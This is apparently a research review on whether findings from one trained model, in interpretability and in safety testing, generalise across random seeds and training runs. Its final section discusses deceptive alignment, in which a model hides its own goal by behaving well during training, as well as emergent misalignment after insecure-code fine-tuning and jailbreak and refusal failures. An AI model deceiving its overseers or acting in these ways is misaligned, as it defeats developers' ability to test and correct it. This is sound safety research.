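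The definition may be one reason for the many exceptions. The main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test as one that attends to the main auxiliary.

Ablating these heads changed the main-auxiliary score by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Li and colleagues therefore present the sign-matching result as proof that attention heads can predict how a model generalizes without causing it, but do not claim that this is generally the case.

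### The case for causal features

*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the bracket study, challenged the idea that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. In the later paper, Li and colleagues compare their approach to twin studies in genetics, which can be more informative than editing one gene that affects many processes. An algorithm may leave traces in a network that predict the network's behaviour, even if those traces play no part in producing the answer.

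In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a feature can reliably predict whether a model's answers are correct on new data only if the model uses that feature to reach them. Other features may happen to accompany correct answers on familiar prompts but stop doing so when the prompts change.

Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, by predicting whether each of its answers was right. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, requires a known mechanism. For example, earlier research had found that models continue "Ann and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a book to" with "Ann" by representing whether the answer is the first name or the second. Huang and colleagues locate that representation by searching for directions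 in the model's activity along which swapping values between prompts changes the answer as expected.

They then copy this part of the model's activity into another prompt, such as one where Carl and Dina are working and Carl gives the book away. The model would normally answer "Dina", the second name. If it now answers "Carl", the copied activity carried the information "first name". Huang and colleagues repeat this with many prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely they judge the original answer to be right.

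The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a simple classifier applied to the representation of the prompt's last token. The figures are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Last-token classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names written in Chinese | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
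| Different currency symbol in a price question | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Example cities all from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Misleading extra option in a multiple-choice question | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Longer passages, with instructions not to discuss Harry Potter | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten such tests. On the price questions, the last-token classifier scored 0.955 before the currency changed, so success on familiar prompts was a poor predictor of success on new ones.

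Counterfactual simulation and the classifier use different procedures as well as different features, so the simulation's better results do not by themselves prove that causal features are better. A closer comparison trains the same kind of classifier on the causal features. This raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.22 in the six tests on names, prices and cities, but made almost no difference in the other four, where the causal features were already at the last token.

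### Two different predictions

Huang and colleagues predict which of a model's answers will be right, while Li and colleagues predict which rule the model from a training run will follow. An attention head that hinders nesting can still indicate that a network follows the nesting rule, just as a side effect can reveal that a patient is taking a drug, but it would be a poor guide to whether that network will get a particular string right.

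Huang and colleagues also found that some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

A purely correlational method may find a correlation that holds in only one population of models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers need causal assumptions to know when a useful proxy will keep working. They also argue that interventions support claims only under the conditions tested. The bracket ablations are consistent with this, since their effects on familiar strings revealed little about their effects on the stress test.

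### Transplanting a representation

An intervention can also test whether internals determine how a run generalizes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in seed, using statements about distances and other relations among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities, using examples drawn entirely from the Americas or entirely from the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses were within 5% of each other.

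Yang and Park trained two poor runs to match a good run's internal representations, and continued the matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training the poor runs to match the good run's outputs instead left accuracy near 7%, no better than chance. When the researchers matched one recipient run to each of 274 source runs, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the source's own ability to generalize.

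This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the representation matters, but it does not show which property is responsible. Yang and Park could transplant a good representation more reliably than they could recognise one. Summaries of the representation's geometry barely predicted the outcome. A simple classifier applied before fine-tuning predicted it better, but only 7 of the 15 best runs were in the top tenth of its ranking.

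### Larger models

All of the bracket networks have fewer than 200,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they looked for heads. In a large language model, nobody may know the candidate rules, and single heads may matter less. The transplant result does extend to somewhat larger models. In the weakest of ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters, Yang and Park raised accuracy on questions that combine two learned facts from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% when they only held the run close to its own original representations. The method also worked at 410 million parameters, but only in deep layers.

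Counterfactual simulation runs on a much larger model but depends on knowing the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Huang and colleagues could use only the format that the questions shared, and on familiar prompts their method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810). They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computing it would require. They also tested only one training run of each model, so their results don't show whether a mechanism found in one run would predict the errors of another.

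*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) scored 48 image classifiers on whether, across picture styles, each used similar circuits for the same category and distinct circuits for different categories. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.58 for CKA. However, the classifiers differed in architecture and training objective, and those differences may be much easier to detect than a difference in seed.

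In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The tools might still help to distinguish training runs whose models behave alike on every available transcript, the problem Li and colleagues posed. Testing that would require many pretraining runs of a large model and a stress test on which the resulting models behave differently.

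## What one trained model can show in interpretability research

The word "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, distinguish such meanings. At an ambiguous word like "lamb", head 2 in layer 3 gave on average 76% of its attention to the word that settled the meaning. Ablating this head and a neighbouring one worsened the match between the model's representations and human judgments of how related two uses of a word are. Ablating two other heads in the same layer worsened the match less.

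Rivière and Trott then repeated the attention measurements, though not the ablations, on nine more runs that differed only in seed. In about half of them, the head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3, and in the rest it was in layer 4. The timing hardly varied, with the largest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step run. The first model alone could not have shown that the timing would recur but the layer often would not.

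### Three kinds of claim

A result from one trained model can support a claim about that model, about the procedure that trained it, or about language models in general, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | In this copy of Pythia-14M, head 2 in layer 3 helps to distinguish word meanings | Interventions on this copy, repeated with other prompts and settings |
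| The training procedure | Runs of Pythia-14M usually form such a head in layer 3 or 4 | Many runs with different seeds |
| Language models in general | Language models form such heads early in pretraining | Models with different sizes, data and architectures |

Trott treats the problem as one of samples and populations. A psychologist tests a sample of people to learn about a wider population, and the sample has to represent that population. Interpretability researchers usually want general conclusions as well, but they rarely specify the population. A copy of GPT-2 could represent other runs of its own training procedure, all English transformers of its size, or all language models. The available models are also not a random sample of any of these populations, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes.

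Results can differ between models in the same family. In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott found candidate heads in many layers, and some still attended to the deciding word when it was further away or a different part of speech. Ablating the six most promising heads had about one-thirtieth the effect of the ablations in Pythia-14M, perhaps because the larger model has 16 times as many heads and other heads do similar work.

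### What counts as the same component

*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott) gives the example of a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the researcher needs some other basis for saying that another run has the same heads.

Trott proposes five ways in which attention heads in two models may correspond. The heads may have the same function, so that ablating either one has the same effect on its model's behaviour. They may occupy similar positions, in the same layer or at the same relative depth. They may develop at the same point in training. They may relate to other components in the same way, for instance by using the output of the same kind of earlier head. They may also correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activity.

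Induction heads, which help continue a pattern from earlier in the text, match across models in function, relative position, timing and relations to other heads. Trott considers only function strictly necessary and treats the rest as further evidence. A shared function reveals more when the researcher defines it narrowly. For example, a clock network and a pizza network both have components that add numbers, but those components fail differently when a researcher removes circles.

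### Heads that attend one token back

Trott tested the idea on about the simplest component available, a head that attends to the immediately preceding token. If A(i, j) is the attention that a head gives from token i to token j, its "1-back" score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)) / (n − 1)

A head that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the preceding token in a four-token sentence scores 0.8, the average. Trott used sentences from a collection of English stories to calculate this score for every head in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per seed.

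In every run, the model's highest 1-back score rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000, after roughly two billion tokens of training text. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. The narrow window in which the rise began is better evidence of shared timing than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be strongly correlated. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores.

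Position varied more than timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence that these heads favoured the middle layers. The results for position, but not timing, also changed when Trott used a different definition of 1-back attention. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that they have the same function in each run.

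### Whether findings need to generalize

One objection is that interpretability findings need not generalize, because the aim may be to describe particular models. Trott accepts that this would remove the problem but replies that the field's stated goal is to find universal circuits. If circuits did not recur across models, researchers would have to start again with every new one. Still, a correct description of one model may be enough for someone who uses that model.

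Automated tools might also make it unnecessary to generalize findings from one model to another, by finding the circuits in each new model from scratch. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory to describe how those circuits resemble one another. That is a good reason for scientists to want a theory, but a weaker one for someone who only wants to understand the latest model, if the tools are reliable.

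Critics could also object that 1-back heads are too simple, and the runs too similar, to show much. Trott chose them for that reason, since a theory of generalization that failed on such an easy case would be unlikely to succeed elsewhere. Passing this test is therefore only a minimum requirement, and more complex circuits may not recur as neatly. Critics could also point out that most models have no published seeds. Trott replies that this makes the question harder to answer but no less important.

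### Matching heads across fifty runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every attention head across runs instead of choosing one type in advance. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 50 runs of each, or five for the two versions of GPT-2 small. Their measure has four steps:

1. Give two runs the same prompt and record a head's attention from every token to every earlier one. Compare the pattern with that of a head in the same layer of the other run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns.
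2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat with every head in that layer of the other run and keep the best match.
4. Average the best matches over all the other runs.

As a formula, with N runs and s̄(h, k) for the average similarity between head h and a head k in the same layer of run n, the stability of head h is

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxₖ s̄(h, k)

In a network with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper networks. In networks with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through.

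These scores are cosine similarities, not percentages of shared heads. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even heads with different functions have some similarity. For example, a head that always attends to the preceding token and one that spreads its attention evenly have a calculated similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a fifty-token prompt. A score of 0.70 on prompts of ordinary length therefore still indicates considerable resemblance. The lower baseline on longer prompts may also partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

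When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most best matches were in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. This is consistent with the key heads in Pythia-14M moving between layers 3 and 4.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected stability. Layers with larger weights in the part of attention that forms queries tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues repeated the training with AdamW, which applies weight decay, in place of Adam. Heads became clearly more stable in the deeper networks, and at every depth in networks made only of attention layers, while the error in predicting text barely changed. The gain was small in shallow networks of the standard design, which also process each token separately between attention layers. Two laboratories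 using the same architecture and data could therefore find circuits that recur to different degrees because they chose different optimizers, even though that choice hardly affects performance.

Instability in a head matters more if the model relies on that head. Ablations suggested that in later layers, the less stable heads tended to affect the model's predictions more, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

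The residual stream, the running representation to which every layer adds its output, was more similar across runs than the heads were. Runs may divide the same computation differently among their heads and still produce a similar sum. If so, a claim that certain information is present halfway through the network should generalize better to other runs than a claim about which head puts it there. However, Bali and colleagues used CKA to compare residual streams and cosine similarity to compare heads, so the scores are not on the same scale. CKA can also give a high score when representations differ in a weak but important direction, as Ding and colleagues showed for linear CKA.

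### One model, many circuits

A circuit can also change when the model stays the same and only the analysis varies. To find a circuit for choosing between singular and plural verbs, a researcher might give the model "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". The researcher then replaces the value passing along one internal connection with its value from the other prompt to see how much that connection affects the choice. The researcher averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Exact scores take a lot of computing, so most researchers approximate them using gradients.

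In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable such circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again on each one. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

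The average index across models and tasks was 0.561. It was higher with newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). One reason for the variation is that a connection's true importance differs between prompts. Even exact scores in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation of about half their mean, and the standard deviation of approximate scores often exceeded their mean.

Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one choice of method gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.071. This figure exaggerates the difference because the circuits are tiny. One has nine connections, the other has six, and they share one, so the overlap is 1/14. The nine-connection circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, so it was a poor explanation of the model.

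These results set a baseline for comparing seeds. If repeating the analysis on one model gives circuits with an overlap of 0.56, then the same overlap between circuits from two runs is no evidence that the runs learned different circuits. To show that they did, a researcher would have to find that circuits differ more between runs than between repeated analyses of the same run.

Better methods can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved the usual approximation, which multiplies the total change in a connection's value by the average effect of small changes. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the shift between two prompts, when each unit adds 2 to the output. During the second half, the value stays at 1 and small changes to it would have no effect. The usual method multiplies the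 total change of 1 by the average effect of 1 and gives a score of 1. The new method multiplies each change by its effect at the time and gives 2, which is how much the output changed. When Wu and colleagues drew new prompts of the same kind, the circuits found by the new method overlapped at least as much as those found by the old one.

Better scoring did not remove the variation between templates, the sentence patterns from which researchers generate prompts. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in 136 pairs of task variants across three models. A circuit found on one variant also reproduced the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. Méloux and colleagues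 found high overlap for paraphrases, but this does not necessarily conflict with these results, because they averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their evidence more directly supports the narrower claim that a model may process what people consider one task as several different tasks.

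Other analyses are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search for a circuit with three seeds and different subsets of the data, and the circuits' Jaccard indices were generally at least 0.8. Some methods also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activity into simpler features. This network has its own seed, and research cited in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds share only some of their features.

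Instability across seeds can be a useful warning. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) retrained its feature-finding networks with new seeds but kept the image models fixed. For one image model, the rankings of attention heads were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.989. For another, the overlap between two selections of heads fell to 0.25 in the deepest layer, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect.

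### Resampling runs and examples together

To make a claim about a training procedure, a researcher has to account for chance variation in both the training runs and the test examples. Sellam and colleagues released 25 pretrained copies of BERT, the MultiBERTs, with a method for doing this, the multi-bootstrap. Here is an invented example with three runs and four test sentences, where 1 means a correct answer.

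| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Run B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Run C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The average accuracy is 75%. The multi-bootstrap estimates how far this might be from the average over all possible runs and sentences:

1. Draw three runs at random, allowing repeats, such as A, C and C.
2. Draw four sentences in the same way, such as 1, 2, 2 and 4.
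3. Average the chosen runs' results on the chosen sentences. Run A scores 75% and run C scores 100% both times, so the average is 91.7%.
4. Repeat many times. Runs B, B and A with sentences 2, 3, 4 and 4, for example, give 33.3%.

The spread of these averages estimates the uncertainty. Each draw includes all of a run's answers, so the method preserves the correlations among them.

An interpretability researcher could use the paired version of this method to test an ablation. The researcher scores each run with the component intact and again with it ablated, using the same draws of runs and sentences for both. Pairing removes much of the variation between runs, because a run that scores unusually high before the ablation will often score high afterwards too. When two procedures share no runs, the researcher draws their runs separately. If one side of the comparison is a single model, the method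 can estimate uncertainty only for the other side.

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias. They measured how closely BERT's tendency to link pronouns with 60 occupations followed the actual share of women in those jobs. Across pretraining seeds, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a single copy could have suggested either a slight bias or a strong one. They then trained each copy further on text with the genders of pronouns swapped at random. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. The paired analysis gave a p-value of 0.001, which is strong evidence that the extra training reduces the bias across runs.

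Using the altered text from the start of pretraining gave an even lower correlation than this method, 0.192 against 0.256. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when resampling only the runs, 0.053 when resampling only the occupations, and 0.132 when resampling both, which is too weak to establish a difference. Resampling only the runs would have supported a much more confident conclusion because it ignores the limited number of occupations.

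With only one run, the multi-bootstrap's uncertainty estimate would include none of the variation between seeds, because every draw would return that run. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes many runs and many examples, so results from three or five seeds need caution.

### How many runs it takes

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a run acquires a particular rule, the arithmetic is simple. If a share p of runs acquires the rule, the probability that n independent runs all lack it is

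(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of runs acquire the rule, a researcher with one run has a 90% chance of missing it. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing it, the researcher needs 29 runs, because 0.9²⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.9²⁹ is just below.

The same formula bounds p once the runs are complete. If none of ten runs has the rule, p could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If all ten have it, p is at least 74% at the same confidence.

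| Runs | Chance of seeing a rule that 10% of runs acquire | Highest plausible share if no run has it | Lowest plausible share if every run has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 74% |
| 29 | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 6% | 94% |

As the top row shows, finding a mechanism in one model is compatible with it occurring in almost any share of runs above 5%. Common alternatives are much easier to detect. If a head forms in layer 3 in half of all runs and in layer 4 in the other half, five runs have a 94% chance of including both.

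These figures assume that the runs are independent samples of the procedure being studied. Fifty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model are only one sample of pretraining. Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, though they are useful for studying when a mechanism develops.

### What one expensive model can support

A researcher who can afford only one large model can still learn a lot about it without another training run. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the intervention and reporting whether the circuit depends on particular settings.

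More varied prompts can also correct a description that is too broad. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 in layer 3 attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb", while head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Calling both "disambiguation heads" would have been misleading even for this one copy of Pythia-14M.

Finding a mechanism in one model also proves that the training procedure can produce it, but not that the mechanism is typical.

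To see how a mechanism might vary between training runs, the researcher can study smaller models published with multiple seeds, such as Pythia and the MultiBERTs. *Position* recommends this kind of check across training runs and settings before treating a link between a mechanism and a behaviour as established. Small models can show which features of a mechanism vary easily, such as its layer, and so which claims about the large model need the most caution. They are a less reliable guide to how much the large model would vary. Trott found that timing was more consistent between larger models, while Bali and colleagues found that attention heads matched less well in deeper ones. A mechanism might therefore vary more or less between large runs than between small ones, depending on which of its features the researcher compares.

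## What one trained model can show about safety

Before releasing a language model, developers test whether it helps with dangerous requests or misleads its users. They run these tests on one trained model. If they later retrain it with a new random seed, the old results are evidence about the new model only to the extent that the training procedure, rather than chance, determines how a model behaves.

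### Path dependence

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, runs of the same training procedure can produce very different models, because what a network learns early affects what it learns later. If path dependence is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data.

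If path dependence is high, one well-behaved model is weak evidence that the next run will produce another. If it is low, one run is representative of all the others, whether the result is good or bad, so a developer could not fix an unsafe model by retraining it with another seed.

Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal of its own and performs well in training only because doing so protects that goal from being changed. During training it behaves just like a model with the intended goal, so developers cannot tell the two apart by their behavior. Developers would need to know which kind of model the training procedure tends to produce.

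When path dependence is high, whether a model becomes deceptive depends on the order in which it learns things. If it acquires the intended goal before it understands that it is in training, deception would not improve its performance further, so gradient descent would not favour it. Hubinger considers this order unlikely for a complicated goal, because a rough substitute already gets most of the reward, and learning more about the world soon improves performance more than refining the goal does.

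With low path dependence, the simplicity of the final solution matters most. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model takes less information to specify than one with exactly the intended goal, because almost any long-term goal can lead a model to deceive. Deception requires extra computation, because the model has to work out that it should behave as intended during training, but Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed. Hubinger's best guess is therefore that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low. The argument is theoretical, and a single run can show different things in the two cases.

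Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. The evidence for high path dependence included the 100 BERT runs and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions and often succeeds with one seed and fails with another. The evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network fails on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then suddenly gets them all right. Hubinger also cited Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent finds a given function with how often random weights that perform well produce it. The two frequencies were similar, which suggests that the path gradient descent takes matters little.

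Neither result shows that runs will agree on unfamiliar data. Networks that master modular addition agree on every sum, but those sums are the only inputs the task has, so there is no unfamiliar data on which they could disagree. Randomly drawn weights that fit the training data can also compute different functions from one draw to the next, unless one function is far more common than the rest. Gradient descent could therefore find each function exactly as often as random sampling does and still produce a different model for each seed.

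Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, separate two questions that the term "path dependence" combines. One is whether we can predict the finished model from the model halfway through training, and the other is whether we can predict the result of one training run from another. Measuring path dependence on a single scale makes sense only if one kind of prediction works badly when the other works well, which they leave open. If that is true, high path dependence would make early safety checks more reliable, but laboratories would have to copy one another's procedures very closely to get equally safe models. A commenter on their post objected that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers might be able to choose how much their training has.

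### Agents that seem to prefer a colour or a shape

Small reinforcement learning agents allow a direct test because retraining them takes little compute. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the agents were then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem. If the designers had wanted agents that seek lines, this would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar setting.

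In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze, which cut training from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Trained agents took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. A competent agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

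Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups included competent navigators. A researcher who trained one agent and tested it only with the green line could have concluded that such agents follow shape or that they follow colour, depending on the seed.

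Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the way computers store images. An agent receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a combination of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
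| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either grid, and training doesn't require it to use both. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer yellow. If the line is green, the same agent can see both objects, and the line has the familiar shape.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the gem over the red line, as expected if they relied on the green grid. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the choice of grid explains only part of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem,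 which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

Some behaviours were much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers had searched many measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some outliers. But each agent faced that choice in 1,000 mazes, so the strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance in testing. If one run in 512 produces such a preference, a developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

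Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold for one checkpoint and fail after retraining. They acknowledge that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

### Emergent misalignment in twelve open models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

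The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They planned two seeds for every model. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as deception, violence and seeking power, three times each. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The researchers counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the insecure copy's average score was significantly lower than the secure copy's.

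Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds, and three more met it with one. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
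| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The results differ less between seeds than the count of two in 12 suggests. In all five models, the insecure copy scored lower with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with the first seed (p = 0.051). Measurement precision also varied, since a difference of 1.00 was significant for one model while 1.34 was not for another. The count therefore reflects both real differences between runs and scoring noise.

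Two seeds also give little evidence of how often a model becomes misaligned. Some of the seven models that never showed the effect might show it with other seeds, especially the one that had results for only one seed.

Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. Both of the consistent cases had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the correlation could be due to the few largest models or to differences between model families.

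The misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning. The researchers tested checkpoints during the 40 training steps and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven misaligned runs, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint, so stopping there would have avoided the problem with little loss in coding performance. But the safe stopping point sometimes differed between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a developer who relied on the first run to decide when to stop the second would have stopped too late. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 in both runs.

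These results have features of both low and high path dependence, so they are hard to place on a single scale. An early checkpoint could look safe and the finished model still be misaligned, which Hebbar and Hubinger associate with low path dependence. Some models also differed between seeds, which Hebbar and Hubinger associate with high path dependence. Predictions about a finished model can therefore fail whether they are based on an earlier checkpoint or on another run.

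The training data also affected consistency. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same sentence openings. This training was much closer to the test, which includes openings about harm and human safety. The seed has less influence when the data push every run strongly in the same direction.

### Measuring harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

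Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues examined how much the measured damage depends on the seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

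Fine-tuning substantially increased this share in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes on one dataset, a Llama model with a billion parameters fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. This was the largest reported gap, and it includes some noise from testing because the models chose their words partly at random. But with 440 requests, such noise would not usually produce a gap of 9 points.

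Fraser and colleagues also tested one fine-tuned model five times and got different scores each time. They conclude that a lucky or unlucky test could change how a researcher interprets the result. When they removed the randomness from word choice, the fine-tuning runs still differed, and only the seed could account for that.

Any one of these runs would therefore have shown that fine-tuning made the models less safe, but its exact harmfulness score would not have held for the others. The same problem affects comparisons. The Llama models were more harmful on average when sampling was more random, but the ranges for the two settings overlapped, so a researcher with one model per setting could have reached the opposite conclusion.

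The content of the data mattered more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on the same questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Its harmfulness rose far less than it did with the human-written answers, and on one dataset it fell after one pass. They also ran this comparison with five seeds, so it is better evidence about the procedure than a comparison of two single models.

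All of these runs started from a fixed pretrained model, so they omit variation from pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 safety-trained models failed to refuse each prompt. The average correlation in these failure rates was 0.984 between copies from one pretraining run, 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.779 between models with different data recipes. Repeating only the last stage of training can therefore make a safety result look much more stable than it would be if the developer retrained from random weights.

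### Model organisms that behave alike

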